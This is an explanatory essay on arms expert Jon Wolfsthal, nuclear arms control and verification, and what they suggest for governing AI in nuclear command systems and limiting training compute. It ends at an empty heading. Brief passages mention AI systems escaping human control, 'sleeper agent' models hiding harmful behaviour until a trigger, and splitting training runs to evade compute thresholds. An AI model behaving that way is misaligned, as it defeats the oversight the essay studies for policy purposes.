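# Jon Wolfsthal on nuclear arms control as a guide to governing AI

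## Wolfsthal's career and the arms control tools behind his argument

Jon B. Wolfsthal is an American specialist in nuclear weapons policy who worked on arms control in the Obama White House. Arms control means agreed restraint between rivals on the number, type, testing or use of weapons. In 2023 Wolfsthal became director of the Global Risk program at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a Washington think tank founded in 1945 by veterans of the atomic bomb project. His program took up artificial intelligence as well in 2024. People who want international limits on advanced AI often point to nuclear agreements as a precedent, and Wolfsthal helped make one of those agreements.

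### Government and think tanks

Wolfsthal worked at the US Department of Energy as a civil servant from 1995 to 1999. In 1995 and 1996 he was the on-site monitor at Yongbyon, the main nuclear complex in North Korea, which had agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium production there. Outside government he worked at several research institutes, including the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and wrote *Deadly Arsenals*, a reference work on weapons of mass destruction, with Joseph Cirincione. From 2009 to 2012 he advised Vice President Joe Biden on nuclear security and was a director for nonproliferation on the National Security Council, the White House staff that coordinates foreign and defense policy. He later became a special assistant to President Obama and the council's senior director for arms control and nonproliferation.

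Wolfsthal helped to negotiate New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, and to secure its ratification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Taps Jon B. Wolfsthal as New Director of Global Risk*. The same sentence appears word for word in *Jon B. Wolfsthal*, a biography from CNAS, another think tank where he held a fellowship, so the two amount to one account. Early in 2026, he described his role similarly to the radio host Scott Harris in *Looming Threat of Nuclear Weapons, AI and Climate Crisis Move Doomsday Clock*, and added that he was therefore "not completely unbiased" about the treaty. Rose Gottemoeller was the chief American negotiator, and neither biography specifies which provisions Wolfsthal worked on.

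He joined FAS in October 2023 and left early in 2026. A January report on AI and cyber risk from the Federation of American Scientists (2026) still named him as the project's leader. On 20 February The Point (2026), an Australian news site, called him the program's outgoing director. In March the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) thanked him as its former director and named Yong-Bee Lim as the project's leader.

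### Limits, verification, confidence-building and safeguards

The simplest tool of nuclear arms control is a ceiling on how many weapons each side may deploy. In the interview with Harris, Wolfsthal explains that without a ceiling, each government begins to suspect that it is falling behind and deploys more weapons, and its rival responds by doing the same. A shared limit can interrupt this cycle because neither side has to plan for its worst guess about the other. But the limit works only if each side believes the other is complying.

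That belief has to come from verification, which is how each party checks that the others are keeping an agreement. The United States and Russia watch each other with their own satellites and other sensors, which treaties call national technical means. They have also exchanged data on how many weapons they have and where, and sent inspectors to each other's bases to check the data. A satellite can count missile silos but cannot show how many warheads are on a missile. The declared data supply that number, and inspectors can check it on a missile they choose at short notice, so a government that wants to cheat does not know which missile they will choose. As Rakotoarimanga (2026) points out in *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*, all these methods depend on weapons being visible and tied to physical sites.

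A confidence-building measure is a more modest step, such as a hotline, a notification or a set of shared definitions. It lowers the risk of misreading a rival without limiting its forces. Such measures overlap with verification. NTI (2021), a nonprofit that works on nuclear dangers, lists New START's notifications, data exchanges and inspections under one heading that covers both, and advance notice of a missile's movement does serve both purposes. In practice, confidence-building measures are politically easier to agree on than verification. Rivals can set up a hotline while they disagree about almost everything else, which makes such measures attractive when a treaty isn't achievable.

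Ceilings and mutual inspections suit two rivals that already have nuclear weapons, whereas the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968, deals mainly with countries that don't. The five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep theirs for the time being but undertook to negotiate toward disarmament. All other members agreed to forgo nuclear weapons and accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material is not diverted to weapons. In return, they were promised access to civilian nuclear technology.

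Safeguards work like a financial audit. A country declares how much uranium and plutonium it holds and where. Inspectors measure the material, compare it with the country's records, and leave seals and cameras to monitor it between visits. They aim to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" (8 kilograms for plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb) early enough for other governments to react.

This kind of audit works best on material that a country has declared. Iraq ran a secret weapons program in the 1980s while its declared material was under safeguards. After that program was discovered in 1991, the IAEA drew up an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. In North Korea, safeguards detected a problem in 1992, when inspectors' samples did not match what the country had declared about its plutonium, but the IAEA had no power to make it comply.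 The crisis that followed led to a negotiated freeze at Yongbyon, where Wolfsthal served as a monitor. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. It is doubtful that an agency on this model would suit AI, and participants in an FAS roundtable in February 2026 thought it might not.

### New START, from signature to expiry

Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed New START in Prague on 8 April 2010. The Senate approved it that December by 71 votes to 26, after more than 20 hearings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019). The treaty entered into force on 5 February 2011 and gave each side seven years to meet the following ceilings, which both did on time.

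| What the treaty limited | Ceiling for each side |
|---|---|
| Warheads on deployed long-range missiles, plus one for each deployed heavy bomber | 1,550 |
| Deployed long-range missiles (on land and on submarines) and deployed heavy bombers | 700 |
| Launchers for those missiles, and heavy bombers, whether deployed or not | 800 |

The ceiling of 800 was meant to prevent "breakout", in which a country keeps a large reserve of launchers and bombers and suddenly returns them to service.

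The treaty's counting rules matter as much as its numerical limits. It counted the warheads on each missile. Each heavy bomber counted as one warhead, although it can carry 16 to 20. A hypothetical force of 20 missiles with three warheads each and 10 bombers would therefore count as 70 warheads, though the bombers alone could carry up to 200. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that neither side normally keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers, so inspectors would find none to count. The rule sacrificed accuracy for a number both sides could apply. Changes in counting rules also make it hard to compare limits over time. The association puts the 1,550 limit at 74 percent below the 6,000 warheads allowed by the earlier START I treaty, but START I assigned a fixed number of warheads to each missile instead of counting those on board.

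Each side could carry out 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites that held only non-deployed ones. At a missile base, the inspectors received a list of how many warheads each missile carried and chose one missile to check. To keep the inspectors from learning anything about the warheads' design, the host could cover the re-entry vehicles, the shells that protect warheads on their way back through the atmosphere, as long as the inspectors could still count them.

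Every missile and bomber also carried a unique identifier. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fueled missile left the factory at Votkinsk, so American satellites could track it from there.

The treaty put no limit on warheads in storage, shorter-range nuclear weapons or American missile defense programs. The Congressional Research Service recorded a broader objection from some critics, who held that Russia would probably have reduced its forces with or without an agreement and that the two countries no longer needed treaties to manage their relationship. That objection is hard to settle, because nobody can observe what Russia would have built without the treaty. The case for the treaty as a source of information is stronger. General John Hyten, then the commander of US nuclear forces, argued that its monitoring gave a view into Russian forces and its limits made their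 future size predictable.

The two sides stopped getting this information before the limits ended. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation over American support for Ukraine and stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States responded in kind. From then on each side had to rely on its own satellites and intelligence. In its report for 2024, the State Department found that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" during parts of the year. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* cites this finding as evidence that such national technical means can achieve a good deal without inspectors. The finding does support that view, but its uncertainty also suggests how much the inspections had contributed.

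In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to New START's central limits for one more year, without verification. President Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. For the first time since 1972, no treaty caps American and Russian strategic weapons. Within a week of the expiry, Russia's foreign minister said his country would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). The United States wants a broader agreement that covers all Russian nuclear weapons and deals with China's growing arsenal, but China declines to join disarmament talks at this stage.

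Both countries could expand their arsenals. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) estimates that the United States could double the warheads on its land-based missiles from 400 to 800, though not quickly, and could put up to 800 weapons on its bombers, some within days or weeks. If both countries loaded every system to its maximum, both arsenals could nearly double, which FAS considers highly unlikely. Wolfsthal told an Australian podcast that the lapse risked "a new era of nuclear crisis and potentially nuclear war", according to The Point.

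The presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, which is at most a confidence-building measure. They set no timetable and announced no plans for arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). There were still no negotiations on a successor in December, when Arms Control Today published *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

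### The FAS project and Wolfsthal's own record on AI

Wolfsthal's work on AI began in earnest in September 2024, when the Future of Life Institute gave the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) $1.5 million for an 18-month study of how AI affects nuclear weapons, biosecurity, military autonomy and cyber security. The institute, a nonprofit best known for its 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on advanced AI development, already favored restraint. Wolfsthal's remarks in *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (2024) were more guarded. "No one fully understands what AI will do for us or to us," he said. He described good policy as a matter of including all perspectives and did not mention treaties or limits.

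The money paid for workshops, and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) published a report on each. At the first, in February 2025, 30 people spent a day discussing AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of attack, inform leaders and carry their orders to nuclear forces. FAS's *AI x Global Risk Nexus Project* (2025) lists five reports. The NC3 report came out in June 2025 and the one on military uses of AI in December. Reports on biological risks, cyber risks and artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work) followed in January 2026.

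Wolfsthal had left before the nuclear risks report appeared in March 2026 and before the Federation of American Scientists (2026) presented its closing study, *Converging Risks*, at a gala in Washington on 20 May.

These reports summarize what participants said and add recommendations from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), so they can't be taken as Wolfsthal's own opinions. For example, *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) advises nuclear powers to begin with confidence-building measures and shared terminology. Wolfsthal was running the program that published the report and may well agree with this advice, but he did not sign it as his own.

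Wolfsthal has said very little about AI in his own name. His only sustained text on it is a discussion paper of about five pages that he wrote with Oliver Stephenson, an AI policy specialist at FAS, for the February 2025 workshop. He also made the remarks on the grant and told Hirsh (2025), in *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, that the Pentagon seemed to have no standing guidance on AI in NC3. In the interview with Harris, he named AI once, as one of the threats behind the setting of the Doomsday Clock. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* keeps the clock as a symbolic measure of global danger, and Wolfsthal sits on its Science and Security Board. He also signed a 2025 statement against building superintelligence (AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks) under present conditions.

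Wolfsthal does not propose a treaty on AI anywhere in this material. He comes closest to the subject in his paper with Stephenson. They note that arms control has historically dealt with warheads and their delivery vehicles, not with the digital infrastructure underneath. They end with questions for the workshop, including whether international agreements on AI in NC3 are "possible or desirable" and how compliance could be verified, but they do not answer either of these.

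## Wolfsthal's case for human control and limits set in advance

Wolfsthal and Stephenson left the question of international agreements open, but they argued that the United States needs a way to judge each use of AI in NC3 before extending it. The Federation of American Scientists published their paper in the workshop report alongside a three-page companion that Wolfsthal wrote alone. In the companion, he suggests starting with the uses that almost everyone would rule out.

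Both papers describe the AI of early 2025. Wolfsthal called AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks on their own, "rudimentary". By June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee wanted the Pentagon to deploy them "at scale and speed", so agents are no longer the distant prospect he discussed.

### The always/never requirement

Wolfsthal and Stephenson start from the always/never principle that nuclear weapons must always work when the president or a lawful successor orders their use, and never otherwise. These two demands can conflict, since a lock that makes an unauthorized launch harder may also slow down an authorized one. By their count, the United States relies on more than 250 separate programs to meet both demands for an arsenal of over 3,700 weapons. These programs watch for attacks, prepare war plans, help leaders decide, keep the forces ready and transmit orders. Wolfsthal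 and Stephenson want experts to examine each of these jobs separately because AI might improve one and compromise another.

Much of their concern is that modern AI learns its behavior from data. When conventional software goes wrong, programmers can look for the faulty rule in the code they wrote. A machine-learning system can react in ways its designers never expected, and even experts often can't explain why it gave a particular answer. An attacker can tamper with the training data, or cause an error by changing the input too slightly for a human to notice. Such systems also tend to perform poorly when conditions differ from those in their training data, and there is no data from a nuclear war between two nuclear powers. An error rate that is acceptable in a search engine would be far too high for the "never" half of the requirement.

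Nuclear operations have also depended on tracing each decision to a responsible official, and Wolfsthal and Stephenson urge "great caution and concern" about anything that weakens this. In his own paper, Wolfsthal adds that Congress confirms or promotes many of the military and civilian leaders who advise a president. An AI adviser would have no such standing. Wolfsthal and Stephenson also stress that machines can't feel or understand the consequences of what they recommend. This point is less persuasive, because radar doesn't understand consequences either, and the objection matters only when a machine recommends or chooses something.

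Wolfsthal and Stephenson also think AI may enter NC3 by default, because ordinary computing increasingly depends on AI. This is probably the best reason in either paper for setting limits early. If officials wait until somebody proposes letting a machine decide whether to launch, AI may already be shaping much of what the president sees.

Wolfsthal and Stephenson cite an opposing view from Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who argued in 2024 that America needs a "dead hand", a system that could order retaliation even if an attack had killed or cut off the country's leaders. Lowther and McGiffin worry that faster weapons leave a president too little time to respond. Their proposal would strengthen "always" but weaken "never", because a false alarm could then start a war without anyone agreeing to it.

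### Sorting AI uses by risk

In the paper he wrote alone, Wolfsthal complains that people argue about nuclear weapons the way they argue about theology, and that their opinions on AI follow the same lines. He finds the argument more constructive when experts discuss particular uses. Someone who dislikes automation in principle may not object to software that predicts when a component will fail. Launch authority is at the other extreme, and the United States, France, Britain and China have all said that humans should stay in control of nuclear weapons. Wolfsthal sees signs that Russian officials think much the same.

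Because grading every component of NC3 would take a long time, Wolfsthal proposes that experts first identify the uses of AI that most informed observers consider unacceptable, or whose risks nobody can estimate, and work on keeping those out.

The uses in between are harder. Wolfsthal gives the example of a screen that shows an officer a green box reading "missile fueling identified". A flashing red box reading "missile launch preparation detected" could describe the same event with far more urgency. A person would decide in both cases, but whoever or whatever chose the wording would have influenced the decision. A rule that forbids AI to launch weapons doesn't address this problem.

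Wolfsthal also gives the example of missile submarines, which nuclear powers count on to survive an attack and strike back. AI that made them easier to find could make a crisis more dangerous, yet he finds it hard to imagine a president asking the Navy to stop getting better at finding Russian or Chinese ones. He also discusses what strategists call a "splendid strike", in which the United States would destroy much of a rival's nuclear force with conventional weapons and use missile defenses against whatever was left. Mobile missiles make this difficult, but if AI made targeting and planning fast enough, Russia and China would have more reason to fear such a strike, even if Americans still made every decision themselves.

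Experts may disagree about which uses are low-risk. Participants at the February 2025 workshop counted early warning among the low-stakes uses, at least where older, rule-based software merges data from several sensors. *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, an undated Federation of American Scientists memo by a policy fellow, puts early warning in a much more dangerous group. History gives the fellow's view some support. On 26 September 1983 the Soviet warning system reported several American missile launches, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, described the incident in his paper for the workshop. He thinks automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment, would make it harder for an officer to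 overrule an AI system.

Presenters at the workshop were less worried about outputs that people had time to check than about those that fed a rapid decision. Judged this way, early warning is safe in an exercise but risky in a crisis, so this is a better test than the name of the function.

### What the workshop recommended

The Federation of American Scientists drew several recommendations from the workshop. They fit Wolfsthal's papers, but they are the program's rather than his personally. The federation called for explicit guidelines and metrics for judging any proposal to put AI into NC3. It wanted the military to turn "meaningful human control" into technical requirements, training and doctrine, and to keep AI away from the most sensitive functions, such as launch authority. It also wanted officials to compare AI with other ways of getting the same benefit.

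The comparison matters because supporters of AI often say it would give a president more time to decide. There are other ways to gain time, including changes of doctrine. The report gives no example, but an obvious one is giving up the option of launching missiles before an incoming attack lands. A president would then no longer have to decide within minutes, though missiles in silos might not survive the attack. Some participants also doubted that AI would help, because they thought quick analysis might encourage quick decisions and leave leaders with less time than before.

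Much of the American system is too old to run modern AI, and they saw some opportunity in that. Designers can still decide where AI belongs as they replace the hardware. The program also recommended investing in human skills, because people who rely on a machine for years may lose the ability to work without it.

The fellow's memo gives a better idea of what the guidelines could contain. Testers would measure how often a model invents information, using data similar to what it would handle in service. They would also stage attacks on it and try it with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. The operator test is important because a human who never disagrees with the machine adds little control. Testers could measure this by planting false alarms and counting how many the operators reject. The hard part would be choosing a pass mark, which the memo does not do.

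### Has the guidance changed?

In 2025, Wolfsthal complained that the Pentagon had no standing guidance on AI in NC3. A senior official replied, "The administration supports the need to maintain human control over nuclear weapons," a statement that Futurism, a technology news site, repeated. The reply is compatible with Wolfsthal's complaint, because the official stated a principle and Wolfsthal was asking for rules on applying it. Congress had already included a similar principle in the defense policy act for 2025, under which AI should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear orders.

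He told *WIRED* the same year, in a remark that PC Gamer quotes, that he feared somebody would insist on automating parts of the system and create weaknesses that an adversary could exploit.

According to Small Wars Journal, President Trump told the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, within 90 days, or by early September. The directive covers autonomous weapons in general, so a new version would not necessarily address Wolfsthal's question about NC3.

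Five days later the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft law that would forbid using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, and Liang considered final passage of the Senate text uncertain. If passed, the Senate text would forbid the use that Wolfsthal considers the clearest case, but it would leave most of the harder uses, such as advice to a president, without a specific nuclear rule.

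There may still be time to set limits in advance. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, say that the Pentagon's use of AI in nuclear operations is "taking a back seat" to its use in planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although work continues on uses such as NC3 cybersecurity. In November, the Arms Control Association was still calling for agreements that would turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards, in *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026). It had earlier complained, in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, that governments had no agreed definitions and no way of holding each other to account.

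### The superintelligence statement

Wolfsthal's NC3 papers are about particular uses of AI in a government-run system. In October 2025 he took a position on the technology itself by signing a statement organized by the Future of Life Institute, which also funded his project at FAS. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. The institute's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), now carries the date 27 March 2026. It identifies Wolfsthal by his old White House title and does not mention FAS.

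In his own comment, Wolfsthal wrote that people should not treat the debate as a fight between "doomers and optimists". He said a technology as lethal as humanity and more capable "must not be unleashed" until its developers and funders know it cannot escape human control.

His comment differs from the statement he signed. He writes about AGI, a lower bar than superintelligence, and objects to unleashing it, while the statement covers development. He also wants developers and their funders to be sure, whereas the statement requires agreement among scientists and support from the public. Read literally, his comment would let a company build such a system and study it in confinement, but the system could escape from the laboratory before anyone decided to release it. However, the comment is only a few sentences long, too short to support much literal reading, and he did sign the stricter text.

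He also discussed the statement in *How do wars change when AI takes over?*, an episode of The General & The Journalist, a podcast from *The Times* of London. According to the producers' description, he came on to explain why machines must not run nuclear and biological weapons. This fits a passage in his NC3 paper, where he imagined powerful agents acting outside their design with disastrous results and suggested that such risks "may be closer than they appear".

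### What would count as knowing

Wolfsthal doesn't say how a developer could know that a system cannot escape. If he means proof, the prohibition may never end, because nobody has such a proof for a large system that learns from data. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who also signed, says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures, but that is true only if somebody can eventually meet the demand.

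Passing a long series of tests would be easier, but Wolfsthal and Stephenson warn of "sleeper agents", AI systems that behave well until a hidden trigger sets off harmful behavior. Tests that never include the trigger would not reveal the danger.

Nuclear engineers have used a third approach, accepting a very small risk and putting a number on it. Since 1968, American designers have had to keep the chance of an unintended detonation below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million in an accident such as a fire or a crash. They can defend these figures because they know what each part does and how it fails. AI developers can't yet calculate anything similar for a system whose answers they often can't explain. A numerical limit would make Wolfsthal's condition clearer, but the condition would still be hard to satisfy.

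It also matters who decides whether a system is safe. Developers and funders stand to profit from concluding that theirs is, so the statement's appeal to scientists in general improves on Wolfsthal's wording. Public consent is no better defined than scientific agreement. The institute published a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, but the statement doesn't specify how much public support would be enough to lift the prohibition.

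### A stricter rule than nuclear weapons ever faced

Nuclear weapons never had to meet Wolfsthal's standard. The United States dropped two atomic bombs within a month of its first test in July 1945. President Kennedy did not order coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe until 1962, when the country already had more than 20,000 warheads. The first limits on Soviet and American strategic forces came in 1972.

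Governments deployed nuclear weapons first, added controls later, and avoided nuclear war, which an opponent of a prohibition could cite in support. But Petrov's false alarm suggests that luck played a part. Wolfsthal could also point to a difference between the two technologies, although he doesn't make this argument himself. A bomb stays where people put it, so engineers can take it back to a depot and fit a lock. Nobody could count on doing that with a superintelligent system that had already escaped. If controls can't be added later, they have to come first, and his rule then seems to draw on the mistakes of nuclear practice rather than follow it.

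A prohibition is compatible with the confidence-building measures and shared terminology that his program recommended as first steps, though it seems to go much further. Governments could not ban superintelligence without agreeing on how to recognize it, so shared definitions would be useful in any case. For NC3, Wolfsthal also recommends starting with the most dangerous possibility.

The two prohibitions require very different sacrifices. Leaders who promise to keep launch decisions in human hands give up little, because few would want to hand that power to a machine. Forgoing superintelligence would mean giving up more, because companies are trying to build it and governments may want it. Wolfsthal's remark about the Navy applies here, because a government is unlikely to abandon a useful capability on its own just because it makes the world less stable. New START is a partial answer, since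 each side accepted limits on weapons it valued in return for the same limits on the other.

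## How far AI resembles nuclear weapons, and whether limits on it could be verified

Agreeing to equal limits, as the United States and Russia did in New START, works only if each side can check on the other. On 10 February 2026, five days after that treaty expired, the Federation of American Scientists brought more than 60 people to a roundtable in Washington on what AI policy could learn from the nuclear age. The roundtable was part of the project that Wolfsthal had led, though the report came out after he left.

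They found the comparison informative but incomplete. Both technologies could cause a catastrophe, both have civilian and military uses, and both have attracted huge sums. The program put the Manhattan Project at under $50 billion and current investment in AI data centers at over $400 billion. But governments developed and tightly controlled the bomb, whereas private companies lead AI research and do it for commercial reasons. Experts also know far more about what a nuclear weapon would do than about what AI might do.

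Participants therefore doubted that anyone could copy the IAEA, or the wider non-proliferation system, for AI. They thought small areas of agreement, voluntary commitments and regular meetings of experts were more plausible places to start. The program's list of options included confidence-building measures on terminology and transparency, much as its 2025 NC3 report had. Such norms take years to form, which is a drawback for those who fear, like Wolfsthal and the others who signed the statement, that superintelligence could arrive before the controls do.

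### Uranium, plutonium and compute

Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote a paper for participants to read beforehand. He recalls that the Manhattan Project's scientists knew before their first test that keeping any single secret would not stop other countries from building a bomb. The physics was spreading, so governments concentrated on the material instead. Only two isotopes, one of uranium and one of plutonium, are suitable for the core of a weapon. Inspectors who can account for all of a country's nuclear material can tell a good deal about whether that country is building a weapon.

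Many proposals for limiting AI give compute, meaning the computing power used to train and run AI and the chips that supply it, the role that nuclear material has in arms control. Panda thinks the likeness has serious limits. Physics determines roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, but nobody can similarly calculate how much compute makes an AI system dangerous. Data, training methods and system design matter too. Private firms also make and distribute the chips, while states have always had a monopoly on the nuclear material in weapons programs.

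He also doubts that AI will have a "Hiroshima moment". The whole world learned that atomic weapons existed from the bombing and President Truman's announcement. AI may instead spread gradually, as electricity did, and outsiders might not notice even a sudden breakthrough. American aircraft collected radioactive traces of the first Soviet test, held in August 1949, but analysts argued about what the samples showed, and Truman seems to have remained doubtful for years. Without a visible shock, governments may have less reason to negotiate. Even after Hiroshima, though, the first limits on strategic forces took 27 years.

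Some of the most dangerous moments of the nuclear age, including the Cuban Missile Crisis, had less to do with the bomb itself than with misperception, poor communication and badly run organizations. Panda concludes that making an AI system behave as its designers intend is not enough, because an organization in a hurry may still skip tests or use the system for something it can't handle. He suggests screening the people who operate sensitive AI systems, as the United States screens those who work with nuclear weapons.

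Panda is least hopeful about repeating the Non-Proliferation Treaty's bargain, in which most countries gave up the bomb partly in return for civilian technology. He calls finding an equivalent for AI "a tall task", partly because civilian and dangerous uses of AI are harder to separate. A country can run a reactor under safeguards without ever getting a bomb from it, but if it gave up the most capable AI systems, it would also lose their help with medicine and industry. Other countries would have to offer it something of comparable value.

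### What the comparison is good for

Nuclear history may still be useful despite these differences. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from it. They deal with the early control of a new technology, rivalry between states, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Hatz found that many of the lessons don't depend on AI closely resembling nuclear weapons.

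In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under an international body. According to one of the works reviewed, the Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Other countries could refuse an AI agreement for the same reason if it froze one country's lead, whether or not chips are like uranium. Strategists have also adapted nuclear concepts to AI. "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", for instance, is the idea that rivals could deter each other from seeking sole control of superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the attempt.

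Hatz included only works that studied the nuclear domain to learn something for AI, which probably favors people who already expected the comparison to be useful. Even so, most of the included analyses of an "IAEA for AI" stressed its limits, citing the IAEA's own trouble with enforcement and the difficulty of monitoring software that changes quickly and that private companies control.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the model altogether. On this view, the non-proliferation system is a supplier cartel, which works only if it controls something outsiders cannot get elsewhere. Chips are the closest thing AI has to such a good, but smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China, and Chinese companies may eventually make their own. AI also has far more uses than nuclear technology, and its military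 value rises by degrees, whereas even one old-fashioned nuclear bomb changes a country's position. The article recommends standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization as better models. Gibbons's *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) likewise warns that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

But the AI Frontiers article makes an exception for superintelligence, although it calls the concept "ambiguous and unproven". Superintelligence might give its creator a lasting lead, which would make its value closer to all-or-nothing. The statement Wolfsthal signed would prohibit superintelligence, so the article is more persuasive against treating AI in general as a weapon than against a narrow limit on the most powerful systems.

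The National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank, objects that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, while AI is a general-purpose capability that depends on chips, factories, talent and energy. That is true of AI as a whole, but a limit could apply to something countable, such as chips or the largest training runs (the computations in which a model learns from data).

### How monitors would check a training run

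Panda and his co-author James McKeon point out in *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026) that AI proposals often mix up two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA works inside countries to make sure that civilian nuclear programs stay civilian, while under an arms control treaty, governments check each other. A US–China agreement on AI would need checks between governments, but companies would have to supply much of the evidence.

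*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) works through one such agreement. The United States and China would have to declare in advance any training run that used more than an agreed amount of computation, and monitors would follow the run. Both countries could keep training, but each would get a warning that its rival was about to build something more powerful. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, assumes that both governments want such a warning, but concedes that a country expecting a decisive and lasting lead would have little reason to join.

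In the first stage, national law would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly run technical body would receive specified reports of chip use and compare them with chip inventories.

Satellite images can help verify limits on AI because they reveal large data centers, which need a lot of power and cooling. But they don't show what the chips inside are computing. The same cluster might be used to train a new model one month and to serve customers or analyze intelligence the next.

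Monitors would therefore want information from inside the building on how many chips it holds, how they are connected, how heavily they are used, how much data passes between them and perhaps what the training job looks like. Some of this could come from chips that issue cryptographic reports on their own use. If the figures were inconsistent, the technical body could ask for access to the site.

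Nuclear inspectors had an easier job than AI inspectors would. *If you can't trust then verify* recounts how American inspectors stood outside a Russian missile factory for two decades and x-rayed every container large enough to hold a banned missile. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25. The two looked the same from the outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable instrument can measure whether an AI system will do harm. Daley's rule partly avoids this problem because it depends only on how much computation took place.

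A government could still evade the rule by building an undeclared cluster or by dividing a training run among several companies or countries. If the threshold were 10²⁶ operations, two jobs of 6 × 10²⁵ would each fall below it but together exceed it, and monitors would have to prove that they were parts of one run. A developer could also get a stronger model without breaking the rules, by training more efficiently or by letting the model compute for longer when it answers.

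Monitors would also have to detect a training run before it finished, because the owner can copy a trained model like any other file. If they discovered the run later, they could tell their government what had happened, but not in time to prevent copying.

### A threshold that goes out of date

The IAEA's "significant quantity" of 8 kilograms of plutonium is a rule of thumb, and the Nagasaki bomb used only about 6. But the figure can stay in place for decades because the physics doesn't change. Inspectors can also weigh plutonium at their next visit, but a computation leaves no material behind, so monitors depend on records made at the time.

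A compute threshold would become outdated much faster. Suppose that training a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations today, and that better methods halve the requirement every year. After three years it would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations, an eighth as many. A developer could then train a system with the same capability using far less than a fixed limit of 10²⁶, and would not have to declare it.

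The physical signs would shrink too. If one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, a run of 10²⁶ operations lasting 100 days would need about 29,000 chips and 40 megawatts. Three years later, about 3,600 of the same chips and 5 megawatts would be enough, and a site of that size would be much easier to pass off as an ordinary data center.

Negotiators could lower the threshold every year to keep up, but this would cover more companies and universities doing harmless work, and somebody would have to monitor them all. Daley accepts that training compute is only a temporary measure. He defends it because a large run still needs many chips, a lot of power and close coordination, and leaves evidence before the model is finished.

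The concentration of the chip industry would make limits on AI easier to verify. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's most advanced chips, using machines from one Dutch company, ASML. If TSMC's chips were recorded in a register, monitors could try to account for each one from the factory onward, much as the IAEA accounts for plutonium. This would make a large hidden cluster harder to assemble. But the register would not cover chips from other makers, and smuggled chips would be hard to find because, as Hatz notes, chips are not radioactive.

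Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more optimistic than most. According to Hatz, Baker argues that governments could reduce the verification problem to a level that nuclear inspectors have handled successfully, provided they concentrate on chips and prepare the methods in advance. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would use verification more ambitiously, to support an agreement led by the United States and China that restricts the scale of training and some kinds of research until superintelligence can be developed safely.

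### More assurance, fewer secrets

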